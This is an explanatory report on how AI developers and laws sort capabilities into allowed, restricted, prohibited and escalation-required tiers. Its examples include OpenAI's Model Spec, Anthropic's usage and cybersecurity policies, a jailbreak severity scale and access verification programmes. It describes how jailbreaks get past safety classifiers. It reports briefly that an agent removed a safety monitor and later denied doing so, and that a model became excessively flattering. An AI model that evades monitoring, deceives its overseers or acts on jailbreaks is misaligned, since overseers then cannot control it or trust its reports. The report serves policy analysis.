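# How AI capabilities are sorted into allowed, restricted, prohibited and escalation-required tiers

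## What a tiered catalogue of AI capabilities is

A tiered catalogue of AI capabilities sorts the things an AI system can do, or that people may ask it to do, into levels, each with its own rule. AI developers write such catalogues for their own products, and governments write them into law. A company might let anyone use its model to debug a web page, let only security firms with verified credentials use it to write attack code, and refuse all requests for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

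A developer that writes down its tiers decides how to respond to a case before it arises. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how this works for whole AI systems. The tiers fix in advance which safeguards apply at each level of expected harm, so the developer has to decide early how much risk it will accept. Caputo and colleagues add that where to set the tiers is a political question, which AI companies are answering themselves in the absence of regulation.

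### The four tiers

Schemes differ in the number and names of their levels, but four tiers are enough to compare them. The allowed tier covers what anyone may use or do without special permission. The restricted tier covers what only certain people may use or do, or what is available only under stated conditions. The prohibited tier covers what the scheme bans, along with any exceptions written into the ban. The escalation-required tier covers what may go ahead only after a named higher authority has decided the individual case.

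The restricted and escalation-required tiers are easy to confuse because both fall between free use and a ban. A person can meet the conditions for a restricted capability in advance and then use it without asking anyone, but an escalation-required capability needs a new decision each time, however well qualified the person is.

American export law contains both. BIS's *Part 740*, a set of rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, creates "license exceptions", which let a company export certain controlled goods "under stated conditions" without the licence it would otherwise need. The exporter checks the conditions itself and, by using the exception, certifies that it has met them. The University of Washington's *License Exceptions* explains that such an export needs no prior written approval from the department. If no exception applies, the exporter must apply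 for a licence and wait for officials to decide.

The European Union's AI Act has a clearer case of escalation in its rules on police use of live facial recognition in public places. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, each use should have a specific authorisation from a judge or from an independent authority whose decision is binding. The operative text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, also applies the requirement to "each use", so a police force cannot gain standing permission by being well trained or well equipped. In a genuine emergency the police may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

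A capability belongs in the restricted tier when a company approves a user for it once, even if a human reviewer grants the approval. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security workers apply for looser safeguards on the company's Claude models, and approved users do not ask Anthropic about each task. One of the higher access levels is for red teams, which attack systems to test them. In-house and government red teams that apply must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. Their access is therefore restricted, and each test requires escalation to the system's owner rather than to Anthropic.

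### Five things that go by the name of capability

In the strict sense, a capability is a property of the AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. A catalogue of capabilities in this sense sorts whole models. If tests show that a model can perform a certain dangerous task, the developer adds safeguards to that model, regardless of who is using it.

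Other catalogues sort individual requests, such as a question typed into a chatbot. Anthropic, for instance, sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from benign to prohibited use. Laws often sort the purposes that a system is used for. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of a machine that can run a warehouse on its own and has the same skills in a care home, but is not thereby authorised to work there with the same autonomy. Access programmes sort users by checking who they are and what work they do. Rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, sort actions such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file.

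The word "capabilities" is used for several different things. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, use it for the actions an agent can carry out on its own with the tools it has, such as making payments and publishing official statements. They chose actions over tools because many tools do the same job and a single tool may do many, so a rule for each tool would soon be out of date. Anthropic uses the word for the kinds of request on its prohibited list, and also for a skill that can serve either benign or harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that sorts people to decide who should get "enhanced cyber capabilities".

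This loose usage arises because each of these rules limits the use of an ability. A developer that "restricts a capability" usually leaves the ability in the model and changes who can use it and for what. OpenAI did not intend the first version of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT‑5.5; it mainly trained the model to be more permissive on security tasks. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable for general use with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners.

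The shorthand can still mislead. *ARC* treats confusing capability with permission as a category error, because capability is a property of the system, while permission depends on where the system works, whom it serves and who oversees it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also separates out affordances, meaning what a system has access to. An agent may know how to fill in a bank transfer (capability) and have the password to the account (affordance), yet have no authority to send money (permission). Changing the password would stop the payment without affecting the agent's ability to fill in a transfer.

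### Dual use, uplift and the machinery of blocking

AI capabilities are hard to sort into tiers because they are often dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

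A ban on everything dual-use would cover much of medicine and computer security, so many schemes depend on uplift, which is how much a model helps someone beyond the tools they already have. The baseline is what those tools can do. In an uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, researchers compare how people perform a task with the AI and with, say, only an internet connection. The difference is the uplift, and it shrinks when the baseline improves, even if the model stays the same.

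A capability threshold is a described level of ability that triggers set safeguards once a model reaches it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold, which a model reaches if it gives "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" to a non-expert trying to produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The review objects that the developer never specifies how much uplift is material. This is a serious gap because a controlled trial can measure the difference between two groups, but not how large a difference has to be to matter.

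For individual requests, developers rely heavily on safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or outputs and can block them. A classifier may block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative), and developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get past, and calls these extra blocks a safety margin. For this reason, when it launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. It narrowed the classifier in August 2026, and the number of biology questions diverted fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

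A capability's assigned tier does not always match what users can get from the model. Classifiers stop some requests that the developer would prefer to allow, and determined users sometimes get what the developer meant to block by means of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

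### One request, sorted five ways

Suppose someone gives an AI model a computer program and asks it to find the security flaws. Programmers who want to fix the flaws and attackers who want to exploit them both need to find them first, so assigning the request a tier requires several other facts.

The tier depends partly on the strength of the model, so two requests with identical wording can be treated differently. If other widely available models or tools can find the same flaws, Anthropic counts the work as low-risk and generally expects to allow it, though its safety margin still catches a large share of such requests. If the model can find flaws that those others cannot easily find, Anthropic counts the work as high-risk and aims to block it in Fable 5.

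A strong enough model also changes tier as a whole. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across several well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. In response, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved copies and increased monitoring. Such a classification obliges the developer to put stronger protections around every use of the model, including questions about flaws, but does not by itself forbid those questions.

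What a model will do also depends on who is asking. In a demonstration published in May 2026, OpenAI asked for working attack code for an already public flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default GPT‑5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With the access OpenAI gives verified defenders, GPT‑5.5 wrote the code, but it declined the next prompt, which told it to run the attack against a live internet address. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which requires stronger verification, built a tool for running the attack and tried it on a local test server. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show where it wants the boundary to be but are weak evidence of how reliably its models keep to it.

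The tier also depends partly on who owns the program. Someone who checks their own code is doing ordinary maintenance. Anthropic's verification covers security work on an organisation's own code and systems, but a firm that wants to examine its customers' software needs a separate approval for each service it offers. Ownership does not settle every case, since independent bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in other people's products under published rules, count as internal users. Teams that attack power grids or interbank transfer systems to test them need the highest level of access, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. A request whose stated aim is extortion is in the prohibited tier at every level of access.

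None of this is visible in the program itself. Code rarely shows who owns it, and a thief can claim to be the owner. For high-risk work, the deciding question, as Anthropic puts it, is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier that reads only the text cannot answer that, which is a large part of why developers have started checking users as well as requests.

What the AI does with its findings can also change the request's tier. If it only lists flaws, a person decides what happens next. An agent that also rewrites the code, or tests each flaw by breaking into a running server, may do damage before anyone has read the list. A cautious company could let an agent read its code freely, require an employee to approve each change, and bar the agent from the live server. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of approval a human in the loop, and it puts code changes in the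 escalation-required tier. The tier also depends on how much control the user has over the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when people receive only a finished product, such as a repair for the flaw, than when they can steer the model.

### The schemes in use

Several of these catalogues are now in use. OpenAI's Model Spec and AI companies' usage policies set rules on content and use, while Anthropic's cybersecurity catalogue sorts both requests and users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set capability thresholds for whole models, and companies that build agents sort the agents' actions. The EU AI Act sorts mainly by use but also has rules for powerful models, and the US government has rules for its own use of AI. Export control lists and the review of dual-use biology are older,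 and governments did not design them for AI, but both are relevant here. In June 2026 the United States applied export controls, a licensing system for goods and technology, to the AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In biology, the same research can help make a vaccine or a pathogen, and institutions had to decide who should review such research before AI developers faced the same question about their models.

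## OpenAI's Model Spec and the usage policies: rules on content and use

The broadest catalogues apply to any subject a user might raise, and OpenAI has two of them. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and its usage policies are rules for customers, who can lose access if they break them. Anthropic also has a Usage Policy for customers and a separate constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have. A request can therefore fall under two sets of rules, one for the model's answer and one for what the customer does with it.

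### Prohibited, restricted and sensitive content

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) divides disallowed content into three categories. Only sexual content involving minors is "prohibited". The model must not produce it, even as fiction, or translate or edit it for a user who already has the text. The model can still discuss the subject factually, for instance in sex education.

"Restricted" content includes sensitive personal data and information hazards, such as detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. The model should withhold the instructions but can explain the general science or history. It can also translate or summarise material the user supplies, provided it adds no dangerous detail. OpenAI's "restricted" differs from this report's restricted tier because the Spec sets no conditions under which a qualified person could obtain the instructions. OpenAI grants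 exceptions separately, through programmes such as the one for verified security workers.

"Sensitive" content covers erotica and extreme gore, which the model may produce only in appropriate contexts, such as scientific, historical, news or artistic work. A historian can get a description of battlefield wounds that the model would refuse to write for shock value.

OpenAI also gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can change it. No instruction can override a root-level rule, not even one that OpenAI sends to a running model, so OpenAI can change one only by rewriting the Spec. The rules on sexual content involving minors and on information hazards are at this level. The rule on erotica and gore is at the system level, so OpenAI can vary it between products or age groups, but business customers and users cannot.

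Developers, OpenAI's term for business customers who build on its models, can change developer-level defaults. One such default is that the model gives information on medical, legal and financial questions without giving regulated advice. Users can change user-level defaults, such as the objective point of view. For example, someone preparing for a debate can ask the model to present only one side. Guidelines are the weakest rules, and the model may depart from them when the context implies that the user would want it to.

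### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

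Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found no change to the red lines, which are OpenAI's commitments on the gravest harms, such as weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. The chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them, is also fundamentally the same. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI put an updated version of the chain of command in the new section on faithfulness to human intent.

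The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects used to be at root level. OpenAI moved it to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but says it may make no practical difference, given what users could already do. At root level, the new text requires the model to treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

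OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance, including the separate sections on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objects that love of humanity is not a matter of style. OpenAI also added a section on human oversight. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the model should remain correctable, disclose errors and risks, and not evade monitoring or shutdown. A further note on agents says that a model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task.

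Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Most of the new material concerns how a model should interpret people's wishes, so the revision matters more for doubtful requests than for those OpenAI already prohibited.

### Anthropic's bans and its conditions for high-risk uses

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, begins with 15 sections of bans that apply to every user, on subjects such as weapons, child sexual abuse, fraud, disinformation and surveillance. Some bans have exceptions, such as the ban on breaking into computer systems, which does not cover security tests that the system's owner has authorised. The ban on sexually explicit content has no exception for art, so a novelist who wants an explicit scene faces a stricter rule under Anthropic's policy than under OpenAI's 2025 Spec.

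Anthropic allows other uses on conditions, which apply in 11 high-risk areas where a model's recommendation can seriously affect someone's life, including medicine, law, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it as a decision. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. A business that meets these conditions doesn't need Anthropic's permission, so these uses belong in the restricted tier. A human still decides on each recommendation, as in the escalation-required tier, but the business usually chooses that person.

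The requirements are lighter when an error would favour the individual. Where the law permits, an insurer can let Claude approve a claim in full without a reviewer, but a reviewer must check any reduced payment. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and limits on factors like speed or dose must not depend on the model's output.

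One use may be allowed with conditions while a closely related one is banned. A government office may use Claude to recommend the outcome of an asylum case if a human reviews the recommendation, but a police force may not use it to suggest whom to arrest, even if an officer reviews every suggestion.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, similarly require human review before a customer automates high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, insurance and medicine. OpenAI must review and approve national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. It does so case by case, and each exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions. This is close to the escalation-required tier, although a partner does not need approval for every task. Anthropic can also tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers, and its dispute with the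 Pentagon was over such limits.

OpenAI used to rely much more on individual approval. Until October 2022, according to the change log in its usage policies, developers had to wait for approval before releasing an application. The following month, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications and turned to monitoring for violations. It now requires prior approval only for a few kinds of customer, including platforms that give third parties direct access to its models.

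### How Anthropic redrew its lines

Anthropic has rewritten its policy twice since the summer of 2025, and the two revisions did not always move in the same direction. According to *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025), a summary of reporting by The Verge, the first revision, announced in August 2025, explicitly named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) had already banned weapons and explosives in general terms, so the revision made an existing ban more specific. The 2026 text is broader and covers explosive devices of any size, along with precursors and delivery mechanisms.

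Anthropic has loosened its rules on political content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) acknowledges that a blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The replacement bans uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) found that the 2026 version also drops the ban on personalised voter targeting. Deceptive campaigning is still banned, and the rules on it are now in a new section. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites. OpenAI still bans political campaigning and lobbying, including a candidate's honest leaflet, which Anthropic allows.

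Anthropic introduced its high-risk requirements in 2024 and has since changed their scope twice. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* gives healthcare decisions and legal guidance as examples of high-risk uses. In August 2025 the company limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The 2026 policy instead applies them whenever the model's output advises or decides about a specific individual. It plainly covers an employer that uses Claude internally to rank job applicants. Under the 2025 wording, that employer could have argued that no consumer saw the output. Rijo notes that automated news content, which the 2025 version treated as high-risk, is no longer on the list.

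Rijo also found that Anthropic can now act if it suspects a violation, whereas it used to reserve the right to act if it learned of one. Anthropic also added warnings to its list of responses and made clear that an automated block is not in itself evidence of a violation.

### A question about a dose

Suppose someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure has felt dizzy for three days and asks a chatbot whether to halve the dose.

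The question falls outside all three of OpenAI's content categories, but the 2025 Spec's default on regulated advice applies. The model can explain that these drugs often cause dizziness, describe the warning signs that need urgent care and suggest calling a pharmacist, but it should not act as the prescriber. The line between information and advice is hard to find. "Doctors sometimes lower the dose when this happens" is a general fact, yet this user may well take it as a yes, so the model has to judge how much to say. Under the 2026 guidance on context, if the user mentioned kidney disease in an earlier conversation, the model should also take that into account without assuming too much from it.

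A business customer can change the Spec's default, but the usage policies still limit what it can offer. OpenAI requires "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional in any tool that gives other people tailored advice requiring a licence. It does not define "appropriate", so a clinic would have to decide whether a doctor should check every answer or only a sample.

Anthropic is more specific about the medical question, since its policy lists adjusting a dose as a high-risk recommendation. If a pharmacy runs the chatbot on Claude, a qualified person must review any recommendation on the dose before the patient sees it. Claude can explain, without review, how the drug works in general and any advice the patient already has, such as a doctor's instruction to halve the tablet if they feel dizzy.

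The pharmacy must still judge when a general explanation becomes advice for a particular patient, and what counts as a meaningful review. A pharmacist who approves hundreds of answers an hour meets the review requirement in form only. If the patient asks Claude directly at home, the user is also the person at risk, and no professional is involved. Anthropic does not explain who should review the answer in that case, so the outcome depends largely on how it has trained Claude to respond.

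OpenAI's Spec therefore leaves the judgment mainly to the model as it writes the answer, while Anthropic's policy leaves it to the business that presents the answer to a patient. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson considers the two companies' rules on professional advice similar and relates them to new state laws, including California's, that require licensed professionals to oversee AI in health care.

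### Fixed rules or judgment

Fixed rules let customers know in advance what they may do, and let outsiders test whether a model complies. They are also harder to get around than rules that allow an answer for a good enough reason, since people will invent reasons.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a model should follow a chain of command rather than work out for itself what is good for society. The revised Spec, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism or worse. OpenAI says the model should instead point out what a person may have overlooked and then leave the choice to them.

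The case for judgment begins with the fact that people who write a list of rules cannot foresee every request, and a rule broad enough to catch the harmful ones will also catch harmless ones. Anthropic's old political ban is good evidence, because the company itself concluded that the ban had obstructed legitimate work. The revised Spec contains a similar argument that a model that only follows instructions literally is least useful in cases nobody fully anticipated.

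OpenAI says it is moving towards judgment because its models are becoming more capable and taking more consequential actions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models therefore need to understand human intentions and values, so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". It adds that they must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. The move is only partial. Mowshowitz still regards the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Claude's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the gap between the two may have widened.

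Neither approach works if the model does not behave as its developer intends. Writing a rule down does not make a model follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT‑4o excessively flattering, although the Spec prohibited this. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Relying on the model's judgment also calls for caution, since a model that deceives its overseers cannot be trusted with more discretion. Constantin reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed a safety monitor and later denied doing so.

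Models also have to learn judgment, largely from examples. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

A fixed ban has little downside when almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask and a single failure would do great harm. Sexual content involving minors meets both conditions, and OpenAI and Anthropic ban it without exception. Most people who ask about their medicines have an ordinary reason, and refusing them can itself be harmful, so the case for judging each request individually is much stronger. Biology and computer security are harder because legitimate requests are common and a mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic offers verified access in those two fields.

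## Anthropic's cybersecurity catalogue: four kinds of request, three levels of access

Anthropic published its cybersecurity catalogue in July 2026, as Claude Fable 5 returned to general use after more than two weeks under US export controls. The company sorts requests into four categories and sets out how the model's safety classifiers should respond to each. A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, removes some blocks for security workers whose identity and work Anthropic has checked.

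### Four kinds of request

Anthropic assumes that attackers and defenders can both use any security skill, so it sorts requests by how much each side gains and how much harm could result.

"Prohibited use" helps attackers far more than defenders. Examples include writing ransomware, sabotaging a water or power supply through its control computers, and hijacking the routes that carry internet traffic. The classifiers should block all of it. Anthropic admits that some entries are more dual-use than others. Defenders regularly practise a few of these techniques, such as slipping past antivirus software or copying data out of a network, to test their own alarms. Anthropic prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and real attackers often use them.

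"High-risk dual use" work could also do serious harm, but security professionals do it every day. Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their systems by finding an unexpected way in, gaining wider privileges once inside, and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. A criminal would do the same things without the owner's permission. A classifier cannot check whether the owner has given permission, so Anthropic intended Fable 5 to refuse this work to everyone until the company had a better way to limit access to people it trusted. The category also includes security tests of industrial machinery, telephone networks and payment systems.

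"Low-risk dual use" is more often defensive. Examples are scans of systems open to the public internet and tests of the encryption that protects web traffic. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin.

"Benign use" covers requests with little or no potential for abuse, such as debugging, installing patches, reading server logs for signs of a break-in, and asking about historical flaws. The classifiers should allow all of these, and Anthropic treats any block as a probable false positive.

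Two requests about the same file can belong in opposite categories. For example, debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse-engineering it (taking it apart to see how it works) is benign. An analyst writing a detection rule and a criminal trying to fix a virus may paste in identical code, so the classifier has to rely on what they ask for and how they phrase it.

Benign requests belong in the allowed tier, and so, in principle, do low-risk ones. High-risk dual use is harder to place. Anthropic describes it as work for trusted people, which would put it in the restricted tier, but in July nobody could apply to do it with Fable 5, so for that model's ordinary users it was as closed as the prohibited category. Security workers had to get Anthropic's approval to use an older model or belong to one of the few organisations with access to Claude Mythos.

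Anthropic left several related subjects out of the catalogue, including online fraud, cheating in video games, automated ticket-buying and cryptocurrency theft. It does not consider some of these harmful, but it blocks others with other classifiers, so a request outside the four categories may still be refused.

### When finding a flaw becomes high-risk

Vulnerability finding is the only activity Anthropic splits between two categories. Anthropic counts it as high-risk only when other widely available models could not easily find the same flaw.

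Anthropic bases this rule on a long-standing view in computer security, shared by the US government, that responsible disclosure of flaws does more good than harm. Defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. If many models can already find a flaw, an attacker can use one of them, so blocking Fable 5 would mainly hinder the people trying to repair the flaw.

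The argument is weaker for flaws that nobody else can find, because an attacker with a jailbreak might learn of them before any defender does. Anthropic therefore tries to stop Fable 5 from finding the very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. It also blocks the model from writing exploits automatically, since attackers can sometimes build one from a public report or work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes.

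Under this rule, Anthropic's boundary between high-risk and low-risk depends on what its competitors' models can do. If another company releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, and enough people can use it, finding that kind of flaw moves from high-risk to low-risk even though Fable 5 has not changed. Anthropic would have to keep testing other companies' models to know where the boundary is.

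The rule is also hard to apply to a live request. Someone who asks for a check of a program usually does not know whether it contains a simple mistake or a flaw that only an expert would notice, and a classifier cannot tell from the wording of the request. A classifier that reads the answer has more information, but it would still have to estimate whether other models could have found the same problem. Anthropic can determine this reliably only afterwards, by running the other models on the same code, as it did in June with the report that had led to the export controls.

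### The safety margin

The safety margin overlaps heavily with the low-risk category, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It knew the extra blocks would frustrate people, but accepted this in order to make the model's other abilities widely available. When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A programmer whose harmless question is blocked may still get an answer, though a weaker one.

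The margin also gives Anthropic some protection against jailbreaks. In what the company calls a minor jailbreak, the user gets past the classifier but only for requests in the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

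Anthropic nevertheless responded to the jailbreak that led to the export controls by training a new classifier, which blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so programmers had more of their requests blocked even though debugging stayed on Anthropic's benign list.

A wide margin makes jailbreaks harder for outsiders to interpret. Someone who gets Fable 5 to do a task it normally refuses has bypassed a safeguard, but may have unlocked only something Anthropic would have preferred to allow. Researchers, companies and governments can then disagree about how serious the bypass is. Anthropic complained that there was no agreed standard for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first or for governments to decide when to act.

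### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 4

To supply such a standard, Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes, one of which is capability gain, or how much the technique helps attackers. The top score of 4 requires expert-quality work, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score because if a jailbroken model reports twenty flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to tell which two.

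Breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. This axis concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak that takes dozens of careful prompts may score low on ease and still produce expert work. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the maximum score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores 0.

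The assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise this level if they think the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise the level when an unreliable technique has nonetheless exposed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, when the developer cannot quickly fix the problem, or when the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

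Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is level 4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old trick for slipping commands into a website's database, is level 0 because common tutorials already teach it.

Anthropic also works through a historical case, Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software used by a vast number of websites and business systems. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

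Suppose that in that month, before anyone knew about Log4Shell, a user had jailbroken an AI model and got it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The capability gain would be large, and the assessors would then score breadth, ease and discoverability and add up the total.

Now suppose that a user jailbreaks a model today with the same prompt, gives it the same code and gets the same answer. The baseline has changed because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0. Under Anthropic's rules, the scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is at level 0 even if the technique is public and anyone can use it.

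A severity level is therefore reliable only as of its assessment date. A jailbreak correctly rated level 3 one month may drop to level 0 after other companies release stronger models. A government relying on an old rating could overreact to a technique that no longer gives attackers any advantage.

Researchers often demonstrate a jailbreak on a known flaw such as Log4Shell, because they can check the answer and nobody gets hurt. An attacker learns nothing new from that answer, but the same technique might still help the model find an unknown flaw in other software. Assessors would therefore need to try the jailbreak on unfamiliar code before they could safely give it a 0 for capability gain.

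The choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain matters a lot, because a zero ends the assessment, while a technique that gives attackers even slight help can receive further points for being broad, easy and public. The floor prevents a developer from lowering an embarrassing total at the last step, but the developer can still score the capability gain too low.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) raises this problem of ownership. It describes the four axes as a solid foundation but compares a scale run by AI companies to software vendors rating the flaws in their own products. It recommends giving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a security foundation that is developing its own scoring system for AI. The author, a security practitioner, is a founding member of that OWASP project and acknowledges the bias.

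Resilient Cyber also draws a lesson from CVSS, the scoring system for ordinary software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its scale. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to repair a flaw, although the scores did not show whether anyone was exploiting it or whether the affected machine was exposed to the internet. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced this approach with one that considers more of the context. A jailbreak score could have the same weakness, because none of Anthropic's four axes measures what the model has access to. The same technique is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

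In June the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency set up a standing process for handling jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce each reported technique, test it on models from across the industry, judge its severity and decide when to disclose it. So far, companies have led this work. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, proposed its own rating system. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy...* (2026), the system resembles CVSS and covers much the same ground as Anthropic's draft.

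Anthropic plans to use its severity scale to decide how fast to respond to jailbreaks. For the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### From Project Glasswing to three levels of access

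Anthropic began choosing who could use its strongest cyber model before it published the four categories. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. These organisations included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...* (2026). Anthropic wanted to give defenders of critical software time to find and fix flaws before attackers obtained a similarly strong model. About 200 organisations had access by the time Fable 5 first appeared in June, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*.

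The Cyber Verification Program, which also began in April, served a wider group but did not include Mythos. At first it had a single level, for security workers using Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic aimed to reply to applicants within two business days. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that successful applicants could do high-risk dual-use work, but prohibited uses such as writing ransomware remained blocked. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent to a successful applicant in September, gives basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties as examples of work that Anthropic's classifiers would no longer block by default.

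In October Anthropic divided the programme into three levels and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic sets these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
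| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| **Limit on users** | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Verified defenders who find Fable too restrictive can apply to use Mythos, Opus or Sonnet with looser cyber safeguards. The programme does not cover Fable or loosen the safeguards on biology, and approved users may still run into mistaken refusals.

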